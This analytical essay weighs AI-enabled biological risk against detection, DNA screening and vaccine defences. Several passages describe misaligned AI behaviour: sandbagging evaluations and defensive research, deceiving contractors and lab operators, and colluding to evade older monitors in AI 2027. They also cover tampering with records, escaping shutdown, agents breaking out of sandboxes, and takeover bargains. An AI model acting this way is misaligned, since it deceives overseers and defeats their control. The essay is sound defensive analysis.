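Much of biology is hard to learn from a book because it depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Biosecurity experts have long been reassured that this makes biological attacks harder to carry out.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that language models can put into words most of what a determined person needs. They conclude that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb.

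The bomber shows that a determined person can master difficult technical work, but he is a single success, and his work was in chemistry. Aum's anthrax project had more people and less success. Brent and McKelvey also judged the models by the instructions the models gave. Hong and colleagues used newer models and tested whether novices could get results with such help, and hardly any of them could finish the work.

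In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at SecureBio, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in a few weeks, even without a teacher, while working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described before can take years of experience. Jia and colleagues accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they deny that an attacker would always need it.

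The evidence for the claim about basic skills is the number of people who have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But most of those students had teachers, proper equipment and no need for secrecy, so their success is weaker evidence of what somebody could do alone and in hiding.

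The novice trial provides some evidence for each side. In support of Jia and colleagues, more than half of the people who had only the internet for help managed to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. But these people also had a well-stocked laboratory, safety training and unlimited attempts, and about 94% of all participants still did not complete the main sequence in eight weeks. The need for basic skill seems to be a weak barrier to individual steps but a much stronger one to completing a whole project.

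Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that part of the remaining barrier was bad advice, which newer models may remove. They cannot easily remove the need to notice when something has gone wrong at the bench. A camera might help with that, but 40% of the trial participants who had AI never showed it a picture.

### An AI without hands

When a chatbot advises a person, the person obtains the materials, handles the equipment, observes the results and decides whether to try again. The person also has a legal identity and a plausible reason to be in a laboratory. An AI acting alone would have to get all of this some other way, and uplift trials do not measure whether it could.

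A misaligned AI might find accomplices who knew what they were helping with. Most people would refuse, but an AI in contact with millions would need only a few to agree. Aum Shinrikyo shows that an organisation can recruit educated people to such a cause. If the AI relied on accomplices, safeguards against human misuse would apply to them as well.

An AI might instead rely on contractors who did not know what they were working on. Most laboratory work looks innocent, so some would have no reason to be suspicious. But legitimate firms want to know who their customers are, DNA companies can screen orders, and a skilled contractor may recognise a strange request. An AI that could never visit the site would also have to trust its contractors' reports.

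Each additional helper makes the plot harder to keep secret. Suppose that each person has a 3% chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody. The chance that at least one does so is then about 14% with 5 helpers and about 78% with 50. The 3% is invented, and the calculation assumes that suspicions are independent, which they are not, since one worried person may alert the rest or a good cover story may fool them all. An AI advising a lone attacker does not have this problem.

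The incidents of July 2026 are the best available evidence of how a current AI would handle uncooperative people. The software maintainer in the British tests refused the agent's code, but with more attempts the agent might have found someone more trusting. But buying laboratory services with a false story is a different task from getting code into a public project, and firms that handle dangerous materials have more reason to be suspicious than software maintainers do.

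Automated laboratories, where robots run experiments specified by a computer, would reduce the need for people to do the physical work. People still own, stock and repair these laboratories, so an AI would need to get permission to use one or deceive its operators. RAND thought an AI without human help would need robots that could do a wide range of physical work, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such robots will exist.

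An AI that works in a laboratory with its owners' approval faces far fewer obstacles to carrying out a biological attack. Companies and universities increasingly use AI to plan experiments, and their scientists already provide the physical labor, the materials and a good reputation. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) warns that an agent with a broad research goal and weak supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. It adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

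Uplift trials could underestimate or overestimate what an AI could do if it ran the project itself. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial often did not know what to ask, and people who used the models more did no better in the one task where the researchers checked this. An AI running the project would ask the questions and direct the work, so a user's lack of skill would limit it less. But in the expert trials, people with years of experience could discard the model's bad ideas, and without them the work might fail.

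A closer test would give an AI agent a harmless biology project and a budget, with no expert to correct it, then record how far it got and how often the people it dealt with became suspicious. This would measure the relevant ability without using dangerous organisms. Researchers have almost never tested an AI pursuing a biological project for its own goals, and this experiment wouldn't either, because the agent would be following instructions.

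A volunteer in a laboratory trial wants to do well, and researchers usually assume that the model is also trying its best. But a misaligned AI might have reason to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its developers would set lighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation of that argument that they could have stronger ones than the company believes. If they do, the CB-2 results would be least reliable for the kind of system that might want a pathogen for itself.

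## Arguments over whether other AI systems would defend people

Many people are reassured that a misaligned AI would probably not be the only capable AI in the world. Few people want a plague, so most AI systems would presumably work for people who want to prevent one, and together those systems could defeat the misaligned one. In 2023 a reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* raised this objection to Bengio's account of rogue AI. The reader pointed out that a superhuman rogue AI would have to defeat people who had superhuman or nearly superhuman systems, and thought Bengio had not shown that it could.

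Bengio replies that an AI can behave badly even if its owner has good intentions, so counting well-meaning people overstates the number of well-behaved systems. He also argues that a hostile AI could choose a pathogen, prepare it in secret and strike first.

This first-strike argument is strong against defences that have to react, such as vaccines, which factories still have to make however quickly AI systems design them. It is much weaker against defences already running when the attack comes, such as air cleaning in buildings, because these work before anyone notices the disease. The defences that friendly AI systems help build before an attack therefore matter more than the number of friendly systems.

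Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, accepts that safe AI systems could help against a rogue, for instance by detecting pathogens, but he does not consider them a "silver bullet". He is most afraid of a sudden advance that puts one system far above all the others. He also suggests a rough formula for the overall risk:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is that a medium-sized company can afford a superhuman AI within ten years. B is that somebody tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C is that somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that people manage to protect themselves anyway. A catastrophe requires A, at least one of B and C, and the failure of D. If, purely for illustration, A, B and C are independent and each has a probability of 50%, the risk is 30% when defence works one time in five and 7.5% when it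 works four times in five.

Bengio's D includes only existing defensive measures, whereas the newsletter's reader was thinking of defences that AI systems would help to create. A July 2025 debate about the ending of *AI 2027* contains the fullest argument about whether those defences would arrive in time and whether the AI systems would help.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research, and its rivals trail by three to nine months. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human, and it runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times the speed of human thought. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

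Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, helps raise the alarm. It finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using its intelligence to do the work badly. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

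Agent-4 then designs Agent-5. The company assigns its older models to watch Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The biological attack comes two and a half years later, when the AI already controls factories and robots across the world.

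In this story, the pathogen kills people who have already lost. The defence fails decisively when the committee votes, after a monitoring system has partly worked. Better air filters in 2030 could still save lives, but somebody outside the AI's control would have to install them.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin's critique disputes how easily a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving aside whether one will exist. He points out that in the scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are no better protected from infection than they are today. He argues that science this advanced should also give defenders cleaner air, ultraviolet lamps to disinfect it, tests that detect infection within hours, and better ways to strengthen the immune system. Machines that constantly read genetic material in the environment could also spot an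 unknown virus, so a disease could hardly reach almost everyone undetected.

Buterin suggests that these measures could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. The table applies his earlier example, a factor of 18, to a very contagious disease (reproduction number 15) and a moderately contagious one (reproduction number 3). It also includes a factor of 10 and a set of weaker cuts invented for comparison.

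| Cuts in transmission | Total reduction | R of 15 falls to | R of 3 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 1.5 (Buterin's example) | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2, 1.5 and 1.2 (invented) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The cuts in Buterin's example are enough to stop either disease. Those at the low end of his range still stop the moderately contagious disease, but they only slow the very contagious one, which continues to spread quickly. With an R of 15, a single case leads to nearly 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with about 1,250 if R is 4.2.

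All of these figures assume that the measures apply wherever people infect one another. Suppose instead that a fifth of transmission happens in places that have none of them. Even with Buterin's full reduction of 18 everywhere else, R falls only to about a quarter of its original value:

R × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.24 × R

An R of 15 would then fall to 3.7. To bring it below 1, the measures would have to cover almost 99% of transmission, compared with about 71% for a disease with an R of 3. Buterin's arithmetic is therefore sound, but for the most contagious diseases, success depends almost entirely on how many buildings and people the measures reach. An engineered pathogen could also be more contagious than any natural one.

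Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because a misaligned AI could be deterred from attacking even if the attack would probably fail only in part, as in the bottom row of the earlier toy calculation.

He also names three preconditions for collective defences to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, including protection against disease, and the attacker must not control all of these authorities. The attacker must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not have enough control over what people read and hear to convince them that they don't need to defend themselves.

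He thinks security may or may not stay under local control, depending on whether governments hand it to a single supplier. He is more optimistic about hacking, because developers with excellent AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. His evidence includes a falling trend in software errors, but he took it from a survey by an AI research tool, and he admits that most security experts are less hopeful. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code, they would be less powerful than *AI 2027* supposes. Their ability to write secure code only helps the defenders if some of the copies work for them, and in the Hugging Face attack even current agents escaped test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

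Buterin wants people to have AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to protect them from manipulation. He accepts that not everyone would have one in time, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff. This third precondition is perhaps the hardest to meet, since the advisers would have to be trustworthy and almost as capable as the AI manipulating people.

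### When one misaligned system dominates

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong, with his own comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in his scenario, and he concedes that careful preparation could defeat a biological attack if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence to help. But he does not expect such a rival to exist. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, which leaves one group of AI systems in America and another in China, both misaligned.

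The same misaligned systems would then be in charge of developing the defences. Kokotajlo thinks they could neglect this work without being detected, because they could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out only the few that would stop a takeover. He compares this with OpenAI, which could spend much more on preventing a concentration of power. Outsiders do not treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about what it should do.

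Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, was more hopeful that people would notice such sandbagging. He suggested asking the AI for its fifty most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the developers could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson conceded that a company in a race probably wouldn't make this much effort.

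Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought Kokotajlo's comparison with OpenAI was too pessimistic. He argued that a few charities could not force OpenAI to change, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and that a company has similar power over its own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built. He had been imagining leaders who already trusted it and worried about China instead.

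The dispute is therefore mostly about how people would act. Davidson's test is useful to a company that is suspicious enough to run it and act on the result. The committee in *AI 2027* was not that suspicious. The test is also better at showing that an idea is missing than at showing that the AI has carried out a good idea badly.

Biological defence does have an advantage over safety research here, because experts already know many of the measures worth taking. If an AI never proposed cleaner indoor air, people would notice. They could also test an air filter with a simple particle counter, whereas only a few specialists could judge whether a new alignment method works. A subtly weak vaccine would be harder to detect, though a well-run clinical trial could still show that it protected poorly.

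If one misaligned AI controls nearly all advanced research, people should not count on AI to defend them. It may still provide real medicines and some real protection to earn trust, but it would have reason to withhold anything that could defeat its plan. Defenses that people installed earlier or can check themselves would be more dependable.

### When several systems are misaligned

More companies would not necessarily mean more protection. The alignment researcher Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo's post, argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. A flaw in one system might therefore appear in all of them.

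The size of this effect depends on how similar the systems are. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of producing an aligned system. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 30%. The real situation is presumably somewhere between these cases, since companies borrow one another's methods but make different choices about safety.

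Even if all the strongest systems are misaligned, they might want different things. Finnveden thinks they would still have good reason to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AI systems took over together, each might get a third of the resources, but people might offer an informer 80% for helping to defeat the other two.

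Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thinks any such deal would be worthless, because people could not make a superintelligence keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and it could rig any tool it gave them for checking. This is a serious problem for a deal that has to last forever. But if the informer exposed a biological plot while people could still stop it, the warning would be useful even if the informer later broke its word.

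Davidson argued that people have some advantages in making deals. They can use courts and contracts that others expect them to respect, while AI systems plotting a coup have little reason to trust one another because they are breaking promises to their owners. A single informer is enough to reveal a conspiracy. An AI that benefits less and less from extra resources might also settle for a modest payment.

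Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such offers, but he thought there was less than a 50% chance that they would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. The AI systems might not need to trust one another if each kept enough power to defend its share afterwards. Finnveden also expected that very capable systems could make accusations against one another that people could not judge. Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company.

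That reply is more convincing for a biological plot than for most others, because an informer could lead investigators to a physical laboratory, where they could examine what was in the freezers without having to understand either AI's reasoning.

Several misaligned systems might also protect people from disease for selfish reasons. Any that still relied on human workers would want to stop a rival from releasing a pathogen, although the systems could all agree on another way to take over. Greenblatt argues that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one will benefit from mass deaths, which is another reason not to rely on their rivalry.

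The behaviour of current AI systems gives little reason to expect that one would report another. Most of the agents in contact with one another before the Hugging Face attack joined it, although at least one refused. Rivalry among misaligned systems might delay or expose a biological attack, and people would be wise to encourage systems to report one another, but it would be reckless to make this the main defence.

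### When some systems are aligned and others are not

Buterin's picture is most plausible if at least one strong AI system works for people. The question is then how far that system can trail the leading one and still defend them. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag is probably too long. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

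Davidson replied that large changes to the physical world take years, and a takeover would too, so a six-month delay should not matter much. He sees this as a reason to prefer several AI projects to one, since the world might survive even if only one of them solved alignment.

They are partly talking about different things. In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress on its algorithms every week, so a six-month lead would be worth about 26 years of ordinary research. That would be an enormous advantage in inventing something new, but it would do much less to speed up pouring concrete or fitting lamps in a hospital.

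Slow construction both hurts and helps defenders against a pathogen. The attacker may need only a few laboratories, while the defenders have to reach a large share of the world's buildings. If both sides start on the same day, the attacker will probably finish first. But an AI trying to outlive humanity also needs robots, mines and power stations, and the defenders can use the years it spends building them. A six-month lead is therefore most dangerous if the AI does not need to survive its own attack.

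*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in early 2026 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a scenario with closer rivals. The leading American companies are only a month apart in AI development, and one of them has a largely aligned model called Elara-3. The US government has Elara-3 and the misaligned Agent-4 investigate each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the government decides to shut Agent-4 down.

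Agent-4 escapes, allies itself with a misaligned Chinese system and helps build up conventional and biological weapons. The two systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer a deal. Elara-3 reports it to the White House, which accepts. People keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned systems get everything else.

Elara-3 does defend people in this story. It keeps its government informed, and human support gives it more computing power than its rivals, which lets it overtake them. The low odds of a successful takeover deter an attack, much as Buterin hoped. But the misaligned systems can still use the pathogens as a threat, as Shulman suggested they might. AI Futures Project adds that these systems would probably lose an all-out conflict but can demand more than their strength would justify, because Elara-3 cares about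 the deaths a war would cause.

The scenario is fiction. Its lead writer says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and Kokotajlo found the course of events a little too fast and too optimistic. Still, the scenario shows how a loyal and very capable AI could prevent extinction but not a catastrophe or a bargain with heavy concessions.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AI systems must obey the law, which a hostile system could ignore, and that the hostile system needs to win in only one area, provided that area is enough for a takeover. According to the post, the "good AI" LeCun hopes for may therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one.

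The legal handicap is serious if defence means breaking into the computers where a rogue AI is running. It matters much less for protection against disease, because governments can lawfully monitor sewage, make vaccines and improve ventilation, and aligned AIs can help with all of this without attacking anyone. A world with both aligned and misaligned AIs therefore has a fair chance of limiting a pandemic if the work begins early and the aligned systems are not too far behind.

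### When the misaligned system is the weak one

The claim that good AI systems would defeat bad ones is most convincing when the good ones are also stronger. Even Kokotajlo allows that it may be acceptable for weaker systems to be misaligned if the most powerful ones are not. Strong aligned systems could find security flaws first, look for suspicious purchases and help investigators work out who had made a pathogen. They might also recognise a less capable AI's plan before it got far.

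Bengio's first-strike argument still applies, however, because an attacker much weaker than its opponents can start an outbreak before they notice. A weak AI also has less to lose than the powerful AI that Buterin hopes to deter, so a high chance of failure may not stop it from trying. Aligned systems would probably make extinction very unlikely in this situation, but several thousand or even several million people might die before countermeasures contained the outbreak.

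These systems would also need owners who wanted the protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, commented on Kokotajlo's post to ask why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. He pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led to a massive investment in fast defences. His objection applies however capable the helpful AI is, since it will not improve the air in schools unless someone asks it to and pays for the equipment.

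### Danger may come before protection

In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Michael Dickens argues that even if strong aligned AI is eventually built, AI will make the years before then more dangerous. He thinks nobody can yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because the science is not advanced enough. If AI speeds up biology in general, the necessary knowledge will arrive sooner, even if every AI refuses to help with weapons.

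Dickens supposes that people would gain this knowledge within a century without AI. If AI compresses a hundred years of progress into ten, they would have it by 2036, with only a tenth of the time to notice the danger and pass laws. He thinks AI could remove the risk completely only once it was powerful enough to control everything. Racing to that point would shorten the dangerous period but leave less time to make sure the AI was aligned. He concludes that rushing to build superintelligence is a poor way to reduce biological risk.

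Axios reports that AI leaders have a similar worry about timing: that someone will make a deadly pathogen before governments and companies have perfected detection and prevention. Both versions of this worry mainly concern human attackers, but timing matters just as much with a misaligned AI, because an early one might be able to do dangerous biology while the systems that could stop it are still in development.

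Dickens sets aside the offence-defence balance because the ability to cause extinction goes from zero to more than zero whichever side has the advantage. That is true, but we can infer little from it about how large the risk becomes. If good defences kept R below 1 almost everywhere, someone might be able to make a terrible pathogen but unable to start a pandemic with it.

One commenter on the post complained that Dickens allows for AI speeding up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. The commenter pointed to computer security, where developers who get a powerful model slightly before others can use it to patch the flaws it finds. Another replied that biology looks worse, partly because defenders might have to protect crops and wild species as well as people. This commenter also thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, because public trust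 and health budgets had fallen.

Biological defence has to be prepared further in advance than a software patch, but much of it does not have to wait for new science. A third commenter suggested steering AI towards monitoring and protection instead of only choosing how fast to develop it. Dickens is right that general progress is unlikely to make people safer by itself. Whether things get worse before they improve depends partly on how much protection governments buy now.

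### Protection that does not need a trustworthy AI

Vitalik Buterin prefers measures that protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep," to measures that hunt down every attacker. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack. A ventilation system is much less useful to an attacker, and a simple one keeps working whatever nearby AI systems are trying to do.

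Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it exists, but he does not think it always exists. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. Armour is more practical against airborne disease, where it includes masks and filters that people can test with equipment no AI designed.

Several other measures need only limited trust in AI. A human can review orders that DNA firms flag as suspicious. Laboratories can ask customers for proof of identity. Health agencies can compare sewage samples from independent laboratories, so that one compromised computer cannot hide an outbreak. Stockpiled masks and factories that can switch to making vaccines also help against natural diseases, so the money spent on them is not wasted if no AI ever attacks.

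Many filters and sequencing machines depend on software that a misaligned AI might hack. Simple manual controls and equipment from several suppliers would make that harder, though they may cost more. People also have to maintain and use the equipment, which is why Buterin includes public persuasion among his preconditions.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* warns against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing better defences is enough to make people safe. It expresses doubt that many such technologies would make catastrophic attacks less frequent. This caution is useful because a filter does not prevent anyone from attempting an attack. But a filter can reduce the number of people who fall ill, and it may discourage an attacker that cares whether it succeeds.

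Kokotajlo's remaining objection is that a country could survive a pathogen and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its people from disease and its power grid from hackers, but be defeated by an army of robots. Air filters would not stop the robots, so they cannot replace work on alignment or limits on how much power any one AI holds. But they would make a pathogen a poor choice of weapon, even if every advanced AI turned out to be misaligned.

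## Evidence on how far AI speeds up detection, vaccines and protection

Even a perfectly loyal AI would depend on laboratories, factories, clinics and buildings to defend people, and these mostly work far more slowly than a computer. AI has already sped up some of this work, especially recognising unfamiliar viruses in genetic data and designing proteins that stick to a virus. There is much less evidence that it shortens the slow stages, such as clinical trials and delivery. A fast-spreading disease could do most of its damage before those stages end.

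### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from synthesis companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with the genes of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical DNA.

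*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that some screening programs did not reliably recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. People from several organisations wrote patches and put them into use during the project. By the end, the programs detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

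The 97% figure depends on computer predictions of which redesigned proteins would still work. Laboratory tests might have identified a different set, with a higher or lower detection rate. The figure also covers only new versions of proteins already listed as concerns. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins could be dangerous would be a significant challenge for the future.

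This repair is encouraging mainly because the defenders looked for the weakness themselves and fixed much of it before publishing. It is weaker evidence that AI speeds up defence, since AI tools created the problem and people in several organisations had to cooperate to solve it.

*ADAPT* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a research programme to improve screening further. An earlier US government programme, FunGCAT, produced three screening tools and began work on judging a sequence by what it does rather than which organism it resembles. AI models that predict what proteins do could plausibly help with this, but ADAPT is still a proposal.

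Screening also has to be used, and a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so the government will no longer rely on companies to vouch for their own. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

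The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress. The policy also does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a security organisation, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills that could do so are pending in both chambers.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on synthesis screening, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that foreign firms may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes new biosecurity safeguards, but according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not yet begun.

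*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are ambitious for an industry in which screening has been largely voluntary, and even if they were met, some suppliers would still not screen both orders and customers.

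### Noticing an outbreak

An early warning system is useful only if it finds a disease before doctors do. On 31 December 2019, software from the Canadian company BlueDot flagged reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Health Organization's office in China found an official notice about the same cases that day, so the software gave little or no extra warning. A program that scans news and health reports, however quickly, cannot detect an outbreak until somebody notices the patients and writes about them.

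Testing sewage can reveal an infection earlier, because people shed many viruses before they see a doctor or without ever feeling ill. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although no one had been paralysed. But they were looking for polio, and a polio test will not find an unknown virus.

Metagenomic sequencing gets around this by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Most of the fragments come from bacteria, so the few that matter are hard to spot. AI is good at recognising which fragments come from viruses. In 2024, Xin Hou and colleagues reported in *Cell* that an AI model had found signs of 161,979 possible species of RNA virus in 10,487 samples, including many that differed greatly from known viruses. But most viruses in the environment are harmless to people, and recognising a sequence as viral does not show that the virus is starting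 an epidemic. To find that out, health agencies would have to sample the same places repeatedly and look for sequences that were becoming more common.

The amount of sequencing also limits how early a warning can come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new virus contributes one fragment in ten million when 1% of a city is infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would find about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01% of the city is infected, it would expect to find one, which is hardly enough to raise an alarm. Reading a hundred times as many fragments would bring the expected number back to about 100 but cost far more. AI might get more information out of the fragments a laboratory reads, but it can't analyse the rest.

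Companies are now selling AI for detecting pathogens. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A model that sorts known examples correctly might still miss a new pathogen in a dirty sample. AI can also improve the physical part of detection. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent so a test can find it more easily.

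Many countries monitor sewage for particular diseases, but sequencing all the genetic material in it is mostly at the pilot stage. A new virus could therefore spread widely in most cities before anyone saw it in the data.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how much time faster design could save. Several used messenger RNA (mRNA), temporary instructions that tell the body's cells to make a protein. When the protein comes from a virus, the immune system learns to recognise it. Coller (2026) writes in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon* that scientists can design the mRNA within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. His laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's vaccine and he has a commercial interest in RNA medicines, but the dates support this claim.

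| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published genome to a finished design | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking doses for the first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results on protection | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Final analysis and US emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |
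| Total | | 342 |

If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the United States could have authorised it on day 340 instead of day 342.

The two days are a little misleading because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. This groundwork could take much longer for a virus from a neglected family, and AI could save a lot of time there. Cherian and Hebbeler describe several such projects at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*. CEPI supports software that ranks animal viruses by their potential to cause a pandemic, and it uses AI to look for parts of the Nipah and Lassa viruses that a vaccine could target. Nobody has yet measured how many days these projects would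 save in a real outbreak.

AI can also design possible treatments. Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a team of AI agents, with some human guidance, had designed 92 nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) against the COVID-19 virus. Two of them showed promising binding to newer variants in laboratory tests. That is a useful result for so little human effort, but a protein that binds to a virus in the laboratory may not work in the body, or may be unsafe.

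In 2022, South Korea authorised SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a particle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed with software. It arrived about a year and a half after the first mRNA vaccines because it had to go through trials and manufacturing like any other vaccine.

In May 2026, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were still setting up a study of how AI could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments against AI-designed threats.

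### Testing, manufacturing and delivery

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat appearing, less than a third of the 342 days Moderna took. Trials accounted for 245 of those days, so the mission cannot succeed without shorter trials.

AI can speed up the office work in a clinical trial. According to Pfizer, a machine-learning tool helped it prepare the data from its COVID-19 vaccine trial for review within 22 hours of recording enough infections, which would normally have taken about a month. AI could also predict where infections will rise, so that researchers can recruit volunteers there and get results sooner. It could also draft documents for regulators.

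But AI can't shorten waits that depend on biology, such as the time a side effect takes to appear. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart, and US regulators wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after the second. Together, these waits take about 88 days, which would leave only 12 of the 100 days for designing and making the vaccine, recruiting volunteers and reviewing the results.

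The mission therefore requires trials to be different as well as faster. Before an outbreak, researchers would test vaccines against related viruses, learn which immune responses protect people, and keep trial sites ready. In an emergency, regulators could authorise a new version on less evidence and continue to study it as people received it. AI could help prepare the earlier vaccines, but governments would have to pay for their trials in advance. Replacing trials with an AI's predictions would be much riskier, particularly since trials are one of the few ways to catch a bad vaccine from an AI that people had wrongly trusted.

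Manufacturing delayed vaccines less in 2020 than it might have, because companies started production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments covered much of the financial risk. Coller points out that an mRNA factory can switch to a new vaccine by changing only the RNA sequence. Software can also improve the vaccine itself. In 2023, researchers from Baidu and other organisations reported in *Nature* that their program, LinearDesign, could design an mRNA for the COVID-19 spike protein in 11 minutes. In mice, its designs produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as a standard design. If people responded similarly, a factory might make more doses from the same material, but mice often respond differently from people. There is no comparable evidence that AI can quickly build a factory or produce more of a scarce ingredient.

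The industry also needs steady funding. In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services stopped about $500 million of mRNA research. Coller argues that this broke up a pipeline of vaccine projects, trial facilities and manufacturing work that defence contracts alone cannot replace. His commercial interest warrants some caution about the amount he wants restored, but a country that cuts this research is clearly not relying on AI-designed mRNA vaccines for protection.

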